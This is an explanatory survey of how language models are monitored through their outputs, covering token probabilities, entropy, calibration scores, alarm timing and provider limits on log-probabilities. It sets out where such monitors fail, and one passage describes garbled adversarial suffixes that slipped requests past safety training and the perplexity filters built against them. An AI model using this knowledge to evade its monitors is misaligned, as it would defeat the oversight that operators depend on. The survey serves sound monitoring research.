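# Output-level monitoring of large language models and whether it can detect problems early

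## What a monitor of a language model sees, and three meanings of "early"

Output-level monitoring means judging a large language model by what it produces: its words, the probabilities it gives them, the confidence it states, its answers when asked the same question several times, and the actions it requests. Companies that run chatbots and coding agents use it to catch false statements, harmful content and unwanted actions. The main alternative is to read the numbers inside the model while it runs, which requires access that most users of commercial models don't have. Whether output alone can reveal a problem in time depends on how the model generates text, what the observer can see, and what "in time" means.

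### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, use the standard form, which in simplified notation is:

P(next token = v, given the text so far) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

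Here z(v) is the score of candidate v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. "The text so far" means the prompt plus everything the model has already written. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so their logarithms (the log-probabilities) add up.

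Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.06 and everything else 0.04. About one answer in seventeen will name Sydney. "Sydney" then becomes part of the text, just like the user's question, and every later probability depends on it. A sentence about the parliament building beside the harbour is now likely, though it would have been very unlikely after "Canberra". In ordinary generation the model can't delete a token, though it may correct itself in the text that follows. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls this the "main structural vulnerability" of the method.

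*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed this effect in practice. (A hallucination is a fluent but false statement.) The researchers built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation to support it. When shown these mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%. The false explanations therefore often came from having to fit an answer already given, not from missing knowledge.

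Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a small dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum over many turns. Then they altered the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in larger models, but not in models that reason in writing before they answer.

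That exception is limited, because fresh reasoning seems to protect a model less from a wrong start to the reasoning than from old wrong answers. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a correct solution to a competition mathematics problem, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and fed the rest back to the model as its first reasoning step. In one version they also shifted the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, solved 94.8% of the problems after the correct step and 28.5% after the altered one. Qwen3-8B solved 71.4% and 37.0%.

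Long factual answers show a milder version. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that in the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model, although that model made unsupported claims less often overall.

A model can still recover from an early mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors early in written reasoning and found that the error reached the final answer in 33.5% of cases. The model corrected it in 29.3% and bypassed it in 37.2%. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer despite an inserted error. Later errors can also do more damage than early ones. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number in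 the last of four steps cut one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems by about 52%, against about 15% for a wrong number in step two. A plausible reason is that the model has no steps left in which to correct an error in the last one. An early error can affect more of the reasoning, but the model also has more opportunity to notice it.

A response usually continues for a long stretch after its first mistake, which is useful for monitoring. In the competition mathematics traces that Zhu and colleagues examined, over 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid fell in the first 30% of the trace. The reasoning after that point was typically coherent from step to step but wrong as a whole. The traces came from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the exact share may not carry over to larger models.

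### What an observer may have

Researchers sort monitoring methods by access. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes black-box settings, where the observer gets only text, from gray-box settings, which add limited signals such as token probabilities, and white-box settings, which open up the model's internal states. For the question of timing a finer division helps:

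| What the observer has | What a monitor can compute from it | Output? |
|---|---|---|
| Text, including requested actions | Content classification, fact checks, stated confidence | Yes |
| Text with log-probabilities | How surprising or uncertain each token was | Yes |
| Several samples for one prompt | How far the answers agree | Yes |
| Written reasoning | Plans and doubts that precede the answer | Yes |
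| Internal activations | Whatever a trained probe can extract | No |

Log-probabilities are a borderline case because they are numbers that readers of the response never see. They count as output here because they describe the distribution from which each visible token was sampled, and a provider can return them with the text without revealing anything about the layers that produced them. This boundary is a common convention. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) also uses it, allowing gray-box detectors to use token probabilities but not hidden states or attention maps. It then separates methods that need a single output from those that need several samples.

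A customer of a commercial model can monitor only what its API (the interface through which other programs call the model) returns. OpenAI's API reference *Create chat completion* lists options to return the log-probability of each output token, return up to 128 responses to one prompt, and stream text as the model writes it. The customer pays for the tokens of every sample, so checking whether samples agree multiplies the bill. The reference also says that support for these options varies by model. On OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor to the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quoted the error message to expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn reasoning off, so if the restriction on log-probabilities still applies to them, a customer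 can't avoid it that way.

Written reasoning is even harder to obtain in its original form. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens but offers a summary to customers who ask for one. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought, a different model writes the summary, and most recent models return no reasoning text unless the customer opts in. An outside monitor that reads this text is therefore judging a second model's paraphrase. The developer can read the original and also has access to the activations.

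So the same method may be practical for a developer and impossible for a customer. The clearest difference between them is access to activations. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* that they work with token probabilities because frontier models do not provide their hidden states.

### A monitor is a score and a threshold

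*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor in a way that fits every method above. A scorer assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each position in the response, using only information available when the model produces that token. A monitor is a scorer plus a threshold. It flags each position where the score reaches the threshold, and the first flagged position is the first alarm. A monitor of finished responses is the simple case with one score per response.

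Such a monitor can err by raising an alarm on a sound response (a false alarm) or by staying silent on a bad one (a miss). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound responses that set off an alarm, and the detection rate, or recall, is the share of bad responses that do. Precision is the share of alarms raised on bad responses. The people answering the alarms will notice precision, which depends heavily on how common bad responses are.

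Take 100,000 responses of which 100 are bad, and a monitor that catches 90% of the bad ones with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad responses | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 sound responses | 999 | 98,901 |

The monitor raises 1,089 alarms, of which 90 are correct, a precision of about 8%. On a test set with equal numbers of bad and sound responses, the same monitor at the same threshold would have a precision of about 99%. For half its alarms on the real traffic to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% with no loss of detection.

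Accuracy is misleading here because a monitor that never raises an alarm classifies 99.9% of the responses correctly, while the monitor above classifies 98.99% correctly.

To measure a detector without choosing one threshold, researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly picked bad response gets a higher score than a randomly picked sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The hallucination detector of Goldshtein and colleagues, for example, averaged 0.7909 across three models and three question-answering benchmarks, against 0.7209 for a baseline that uses only probabilities.

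AUROC ignores the base rate because it compares one bad response with one sound response, whereas PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, depends on the base rate. Random scoring gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of bad responses, 0.001 in the example. If the example monitor could give only two scores, "alarm" and "no alarm", its AUROC would be about 0.95 and its PR-AUC about 0.07. Both numbers are correct, but they would lead someone deciding whether to install the monitor to opposite conclusions.

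Monitors that run while the model is writing also risk a false alarm at every token. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of tokens, independently of one another, its chance of getting through a sound 400-token response without an alarm is 0.99 to the power of 400, or about 2%. Real monitors do somewhat better because the scores of neighbouring tokens tend to be correlated. De Negri and colleagues therefore count false alarms per response. They set a limit, such as false alarms on 5% of sound responses, find the lowest threshold that stays within it on one set of data, and keep that threshold for the test.

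### Three deadlines

In an invented example, a user asks how much interest a loan of €10,000 will cost at 6% a year, repaid in equal monthly instalments over five years. The model begins by restating the terms correctly. At token 40 it turns to the formula for simple interest, which is the wrong one here because the debt shrinks with each payment. It explains the formula accurately. At token 120 it makes its first false statement, that the interest will be €3,000, when the right figure is about €1,600. It then gives some worked detail and ends at token 400 by answering that the user will repay €13,000.

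An alarm could be early here with respect to three different events.

The onset is the point where the failure starts in the text, here token 120. An alarm at token 90 is an early warning with a lead time of 30 tokens. The text contains no false sentence between tokens 40 and 120, so even a perfect monitor that checks statements against the facts would find no errors there.

Delivery is the moment when a reader sees the false statement or, for a model that can act, when a program carries out the action the model requested. The operator partly controls when this happens. If the application streams the text, the reader sees the false figure almost as soon as the model writes it. An alarm at token 400 is still in time if the operator holds the response until it is complete, but at 50 tokens a second the user then waits eight seconds for the first word. The wait may matter less for an action,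 since nothing happens until the program executes the request.

Commitment is the point after which the model's answer rarely changes. One could find it by rerunning the model many times from different tokens in this response. If half the reruns from token 39 ended with the right figure and almost none from token 41 did, the model committed at token 40. Studies measure commitment in several ways, and "When a model commits to an answer" covers their results.

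| First alarm at token | Before commitment (40)? | Before onset (120)? | Before a reader of streamed text sees it? | Before a reader of a held response sees it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 90 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 150 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 400 | No | No | No | Yes |

Each deadline allows a different remedy. An alarm before delivery lets the operator withhold the text. An alarm before the onset lets the operator stop a stream while everything in it is still true. An alarm before commitment might allow a milder intervention, such as a prompt to reconsider, because the model can still easily reach the right answer. After commitment the model can't go back, but the software can cut the text to an earlier point and have the model write again from there. Zhu and colleagues did this with failed mathematics traces, restarting from the last valid step, and in more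 than 20% of them at least one new continuation reached the correct answer. However, this requires knowing how far back to cut, and an alarm at token 90 doesn't show that the trouble began at token 40.

The onset, and therefore any reported lead time, also depends on how annotators define the failure. Someone who annotates false statements will place the onset at token 120. Zhu and colleagues label a reasoning step invalid if it introduces an error that prevents the correct answer, and by that rule the failure probably begins at token 40, with the choice of formula. The alarm at token 90 is 30 tokens early by the first rule and 50 tokens late by the second.

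### Classifying, detecting and warning

De Negri and colleagues separate three tasks for a monitor. Response classification means deciding once, from the finished text, whether the response failed. Failure detection means deciding at each token whether the failure has already started. Early warning means deciding whether the current token lies in a window just before the failure starts. On the loan answer, a classifier would give its result at token 400, a detector should flag token 120 and every later token, and a warning system should flag some token before 120.

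A monitor can be excellent at detecting errors but useless at warning of them in advance. A program that looks up every figure in the response would detect the false €3,000 as soon as it appeared, but would never warn of it beforehand. Response-level AUROC, a common measure, hides this difference because it usually takes the highest score anywhere in the response and ignores where that score occurred. In PREWARN, an evaluation that De Negri and colleagues built around this problem, a rule that used only the length of the response had an almost perfect AUROC, though it could never raise an alarm before the failure.

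The same problem arose earlier in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Kamran and colleagues of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. This fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance, for those made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A language-model monitor can similarly score well by detecting failures that have already appeared in the output.

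## Perplexity and other signals from token probabilities

A monitor that uses token probabilities needs almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates them. It gets a new value with every token, so it could in principle raise an alarm at any point in a response. But token probabilities measure how likely the model found the text, which is only loosely related to whether the text is correct.

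### Perplexity, entropy and margin

Perplexity condenses the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote into one number. For N tokens with probabilities p(1) to p(N):

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(i))

Four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a joint probability of 1/64, and their perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. This is equivalent to choosing among about 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model assigns probability 1 to every token in the text.

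Entropy describes the whole distribution at one position, including the tokens that the model did not write:

entropy = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The margin is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely.

In the earlier example, Canberra had a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.06 and everything else 0.04. If "everything else" counts as a single token, the entropy is 0.39 and the margin 0.84, whichever token the software then draws. The perplexity of the drawn token is 1.1 if it is Canberra and 16.7 if it is Sydney. Entropy and margin can therefore show that the next token is uncertain before the software draws it, while perplexity shows afterwards that the drawn token was unlikely.

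Entropy and margin can also rank the uncertainty of two predictions in opposite orders. Two tokens with probability 0.5 each give a margin of 0 and an entropy of 0.69. One token at 0.3 and seven at 0.1 give a margin of 0.2 and an entropy of 1.97. The first case is more uncertain by margin but less uncertain by entropy. Neither measure shows whether the competing tokens lead to different answers or to different wordings of the same answer.

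Outside observers rarely see a model's full probability distribution over next tokens. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) computed entropy from the 20 most likely tokens, which they say is the most that commercial APIs expose. They found little difference from using the full vocabulary.

### What an average hides

A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a perplexity of 1.11. If one of those tokens, perhaps the name of the wrong formula, had a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity would rise to only 1.16. A threshold low enough to flag this response would also flag a sound one in which every token had a probability of 0.86.

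Perplexity is 100 for the odd token alone, but only 1.74 over a ten-token window that includes it. Researchers therefore often compute average values over a sliding window and keep the highest perplexity. Shorter windows make mistakes easier to spot, but they also give more weight to harmless surprises such as an unusual surname. Longer responses contain more windows, so their highest value tends to be higher even when nothing has gone wrong.

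### Surprise is not error

Perplexity doesn't measure truth. If a misconception is common in the training data, the model may repeat it with high probability. False sentences that fit an earlier mistake also lower a text's perplexity, while a correct serial number or rare chemical name can raise it. When a model is stuck repeating a phrase, it assigns higher probability to each repetition, which helps explain why token probabilities give little warning of loops ("Measuring whether an alarm comes early enough" presents the evidence and a comparison with a trained verifier). Perplexity doesn't measure harm either, since fluent instructions for a burglary can be as predictable as fluent instructions for baking a cake.

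A model's confidence in its final answer can be especially misleading after it writes out its reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which studied models that take both images and text, found that reasoning raised the probabilities of the answer tokens on average. The increase reflected the model's commitment to the reasoning it had already written rather than less uncertainty about whether the answer was correct.

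Memoli Buffa and Del Corro measured how well perplexity separates wrong answers from right ones on three mathematics benchmarks. They also tested the sum of the negative log-probabilities, which, unlike perplexity, isn't divided by the number of tokens. The table shows the AUROC of each.

| Model and score | MATH | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, perplexity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
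| Phi-3.5-mini, sum | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, perplexity | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, sum | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

For GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a random wrong answer had higher perplexity than a random right one only a third of the time, so flagging high perplexity would have been worse than guessing at random. The sum of the token log-probabilities did much better on the same responses. The two scores differ only in whether they adjust for response length, so length probably explains most of the improvement. The study cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, which may exaggerate the effect, because a response cut off before its final answer is both long and wrong.

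All of these scores use the model's own probabilities. A monitor can instead feed the text to a second model and measure how improbable the text is under that model. This works even when the provider of the first model returns only text, and also on prompts, which no model wrote. But the score then depends on what the second model has learned. If a small model scores the text of a larger one, correct but obscure facts may look like mistakes.

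Filters for prompts were an early use of this idea. In 2023, researchers found that adding strings of garbled text to a request could get it past a model's safety training. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored prompts with the older GPT-2 and found that such strings had very high perplexity. Perplexity alone flagged too many ordinary prompts, so they combined it with the prompt's length. Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a similar filter, including a version that scored the prompt one window of text at a time. Both filters miss harmful requests written in plain English.

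### Stopping a line of reasoning early

Token probabilities have been more useful for saving computation. A common way to answer a hard question is to sample many written solutions, called traces, and take the most frequent answer. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 68% to 82% but took 511 extra traces per question. The paper's method, DeepConf, uses token probabilities to stop unpromising traces before they finish.

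DeepConf scores each token by the average negative log-probability of the k most likely candidates at that position. The score is high when the model is confident, because the other candidates then have very low probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large. With two candidates, a split of 0.99 and 0.01 scores 2.31 and an even split scores 0.69.

For each question, the method first generates 16 complete traces, averages the score over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and records each trace's lowest average. It uses these lowest averages to set a threshold that would keep either the most confident 10% or 90% of traces. It then generates new traces, stopping any whose current window average falls below the threshold. It takes a vote over the answers from the remaining traces, giving more weight to the confident ones, and stops generating when one answer holds 95% of the weight or the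 number of traces reaches a limit.

With the strict 10% setting and a limit of 512 traces, GPT-OSS-120B scored 97.9% on AIME 2025, against 97.1% for ordinary voting, and used 84.7% fewer tokens. DeepSeek-8B rose from 86.7% to 92.5% on AIME 2024 with 77.9% fewer tokens. Accuracy fell in a few cases, such as GPT-OSS-120B's drop from 92.8% to 92.0% on HMMT 2025, another competition. Fu and colleagues ran these tests by resampling from 4,096 finished traces per problem. They name confident but wrong traces as a key limitation.

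This is a good way to save tokens, but the same rule would make a very poor alarm. DeepSeek-8B solved 83% of the AIME 2024 problems with a single trace. If the threshold keeps a tenth of the traces, it stops 90 out of every 100, including at least 73 that would have been right, so at least 88% of correct traces would set off a false alarm. The vote still works because it needs only a few good traces, and stopping a trace by mistake wastes only the tokens already used. The threshold also comes from 16 complete answers to the same question, which an operator who wants to check a single response doesn't have.

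### Length as a rival explanation

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one across four benchmarks, though the two groups overlapped a lot. A confidence score that depends on length can therefore look informative even if it adds no information beyond the token count.

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tests token count alone as an uncertainty score. For the reasoning model OpenThinker2-32B, token count had an average AUROC of 0.728 over ten datasets. The probability of the whole sequence reached 0.744, but it also depends on length because it is the product of the token probabilities, which are below 1.

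The length of the working predicted errors better than chance even among mathematics questions of similar difficulty, which suggests that the link is not only due to hard questions needing more working and producing more errors. Devic and colleagues point to "forking" tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model tends to spread its probability over many options. Counting the 50 kinds of token with the highest average entropy gave an AUROC of 0.738, and the count correlated closely with length, so length and token entropy seem partly to measure the same uncertainty.

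Devic and colleagues also concluded that length becomes informative only after a model is trained to reason. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On competition problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in reasoning models and 0.878 in the others, which suggests that length is informative when a task's answers vary in length, with or without that training. The second study seems more convincing on this point because Devic and colleagues tested only models derived from Qwen. The second study also found that length transfers poorly to new kinds of data, where its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 in all eight models, more than that of any other signal measured.

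*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) examines this concern for DeepConf, using 16 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on each of 500 problems. The AUROCs below compare right and wrong traces for the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty can't affect them.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
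| Lowest window after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

With the effect of length removed, the confidence score was no better than guessing. The cause was the problem with minima described above. The model's confidence drifts slowly, so even an average over 2,048 tokens varies along the trace, and a longer trace gives it more chances to reach a low value. Mallappa found that within individual MATH500 traces, the lowest window average so far fell by a mean of 0.74 between token 2,048 and token 6,144. When she shuffled the values within each trace to remove the drift, it fell by only 0.15.

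Stopping traces early didn't help here either. With half the tokens, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy on MATH500, while the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. This doesn't refute the gains that Fu and colleagues reported for much larger models on harder problems, since Mallappa's model was small and 75% of its finished GSM8K traces were shorter than a single window. But it does suggest that researchers should compare a confidence score with trace length before concluding that the score detects errors.

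Length itself is a poor basis for an early warning, as the length-only rule in PREWARN showed.

### When the uncertainty occurs

One way to limit the effect of length is to look only at the start. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, defined the instability of token t as:

I(t) = D(t) + H(t)

H(t) is the entropy, and D(t) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current distribution and the previous one. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and reaches log 2, about 0.69, if they share no tokens. A response's score is its highest I(t).

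On 300 school arithmetic problems, this score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74 in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. When the models always chose the most likely next token and the score used only the first 50 tokens, the AUROC was 0.605 in one model and 0.665 in the other. The score therefore carries some information early, but responses were capped at 128 tokens, so 50 tokens could be much of a response. The divergence contributed little on its own, since the AUROC in the Llama model was about 0.52 without entropy.

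Instability can also come before a recovery. In a separate run of 100 responses, accuracy was 46% when instability peaked in the first quarter of the response and 14% when it peaked in the second half, though the late group had only 14 responses, two of them correct. The pattern is plausible because early instability leaves the model time to recover. A monitor can't use it directly while the model is writing, because at token 30 there is no way to tell how long the response will be or whether a higher peak is still to come.

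Some errors occur without any instability. Chen and colleagues call them "stable-but-wrong". These errors dominated on ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, where high instability was associated with correct answers.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, also tracked uncertainty from step to step, but used the entropy of final answers rather than of the next token. After each reasoning step, the model completed the solution five times, and the entropy was zero if all five answers agreed. This takes about 1,500 tokens per question but ignores uncertainty that is only about wording.

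In a first test on 300 arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 68.8% of the time when this entropy never rose from one step to the next (beyond a tiny tolerance) and 46.8% of the time when it rose at least once. The total drop in entropy did not predict whether an answer was right, partly because some solutions converged quickly on a wrong answer. The accuracy gap between the two groups was 11.5 percentage points on the full set of 1,319 arithmetic problems and 33.3 points on 500 competition problems.

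If any rise in entropy had triggered an alarm, the alarm would have caught 42 of the 111 wrong answers in the first test (38%) and falsely flagged 37 of the 189 right ones (20%). Length was again a strong alternative signal. Ranking the solutions from shortest to longest did about as well overall when Zhao measured accuracy across every possible cut-off. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* also used the shape of the uncertainty signal, such as its slope, and reached an AUROC of up to 0.807 across five models.

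*Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) uses mean token entropy to decide whether a model should keep working on a problem. The model first makes a full attempt of up to 8,192 tokens. If the mean entropy is below a threshold, the software accepts the answer. Otherwise, the model gets up to three more rounds to refine it. The threshold is the mean entropy of correct answers in a small calibration set, so the model will unnecessarily refine roughly half of its correct first attempts.

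On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS 120B used 40% fewer tokens than it did with all four rounds, and 95% of the answers below the entropy threshold were correct. For GPT-OSS 20B on AIME 2024, the paper reports both no loss of accuracy and a loss of two points. The signal was absent in Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, where right and wrong answers had nearly the same mean entropy (0.242 and 0.255 bits). Sharma and Chopra attribute this to its lack of reinforcement learning for reasoning, but one model isn't much evidence for that. The software decides whether to stop only after the first attempt is complete, so the method can save later rounds but can't detect a problem during the first.

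All these studies of reasoning check their scores against the final answer and don't mark where the reasoning first went wrong. So even a score that works well on the first 50 tokens doesn't show that an alarm would have come before the error. The section "When a model commits to an answer" covers other research that uses token uncertainty to look for the point of commitment.

### Estimating accuracy by subject

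A score that is too noisy to judge one response can still be useful across thousands. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro estimated a model's accuracy on each kind of question it receives, without checking the answers. They summarised the entropy of each response with statistics such as its mean, maximum and spread. A small classifier, trained on questions with known answers, converted these statistics into a probability that the response was right. They then averaged the probabilities over each group of questions to estimate the model's accuracy on that group.

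The study tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks. When the classifier was trained on only two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, its accuracy estimates for the other eight were off by an average of 3 percentage points for the best model and 15 for the worst. This worked even when the classifier could barely tell whether a single response was correct, because its errors largely cancelled out in the average. Across all the training sets tested, a simple threshold on each response's maximum entropy did better than the classifier, with a median error of 8 points against 13.

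Results on open-ended conversations were more mixed. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used real user prompts in 11 categories and had another language model grade the responses. They then tried to predict the average grade in each category they had left out of training. In four of the nine models, predictions and grades had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.91. In the other five, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero. Response length doesn't explain the successes. For Phi-3.5-mini, length alone had a correlation of 0.13, against 0.91 for entropy. Nobody yet knows why some models show the effect and others don't. An operator would therefore have to test for it on the model in use, and again after changing settings such as the sampling temperature.

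This could show an operator that quality has dropped across a group of answers, such as those to tax questions, before anyone has graded them, but it can't stop an individual bad answer from reaching a user.

### Who can still get log-probabilities

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro chose log-probabilities partly because most APIs expose them. This reason is much weaker for the newest closed models. *SELFDOUBT*, a paper on inferring a model's doubt from its written reasoning, says that commercial reasoning APIs expose neither the scores behind the probabilities nor the probabilities of the reasoning tokens.

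A contributor to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates OpenAI's restriction to o1-preview, its first reasoning model. In January 2026 a user reported in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models still returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, unless the user also required the answer in a fixed data format. Customers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6.2. OpenAI has archived its guide to log-probabilities, *Using logprobs* (2023).

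Google also seems to be dropping support for log-probabilities. J_Kvt's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that they worked in Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in the two newer models. Another thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer API leaves out the log-probability settings. *API Coverage*, an unofficial list of parameters for Anthropic's Claude API, has none for log-probabilities.

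Providers may have reasons to withhold log-probabilities. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) showed that 20 of them from a single request are enough to work out the numerical format in which a model computes its scores. The paper did this for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, which still returned log-probabilities.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models in the experiments above, can record every token probability. Customers of the newest closed models mostly have to estimate confidence from the text itself, by asking the model how sure it is or comparing several of its answers.

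## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A model is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, about 60% of the time when it states 60%, and so on. Checking calibration requires many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't show whether 90% was accurate.

### Two scores for confidence

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

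ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |conf(b) − acc(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, conf(b) their average confidence and acc(b) the share that are right. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared gap between the confidence p(i) in each answer and the outcome y(i), which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p(i) − y(i))²

Lower is better for both the ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.20 in the first bin and equals it in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The Brier score is 0.245.

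The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 80 of the answers given with 60% confidence had been right, and all 200 answers had been in one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy would both have been 75%. The ECE would then have been zero, even though the model was 20 points too cautious in the 60% group and 20 points too confident in the other. The Brier score doesn't use bins, and a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

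Neither score shows whether confidence can be used to flag wrong answers. In the original example, 130 of the 200 answers were right, or 65%. A model that stated 65% confidence for each answer would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.2275, better than the first model on both. But its confidence could not separate wrong answers from right ones, because any threshold would flag either all 200 or none, so its AUROC is 0.5. The overconfident model has an AUROC of 0.555, which is poor but better than chance.

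Calibration is also easier to repair than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An operator who learns that the model's "90%" answers are right 70% of the time can replace 90% with 70%, which brings the ECE to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.555, because relabelling doesn't change the order of the answers or separate two answers that came with the same confidence.

Real models can be badly calibrated and still rank their answers fairly well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. Of these, 87 were clearly stated and still open. The model gave them an average probability of 61.7% and settled nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse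 than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50% every time. The AUROC was still 0.714, and the model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70.

A mathematician with time for only 17 attempts would benefit from following that ranking, but the AUROC estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes, several of them on linked problems. The selection probably exaggerated the overconfidence, because the model chose problems where it rated its chances highly, and those are more likely to be problems where it overestimated them.

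### Where the number comes from

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its answer. This probability is simplest to measure on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared these probabilities with accuracy on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

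Confidence is harder to measure in free text because a model's probability is split between wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", so the probability of either wording understates the model's confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore examined the probability of each meaning instead of each wording. Measured this way, models trained only on raw text were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer.

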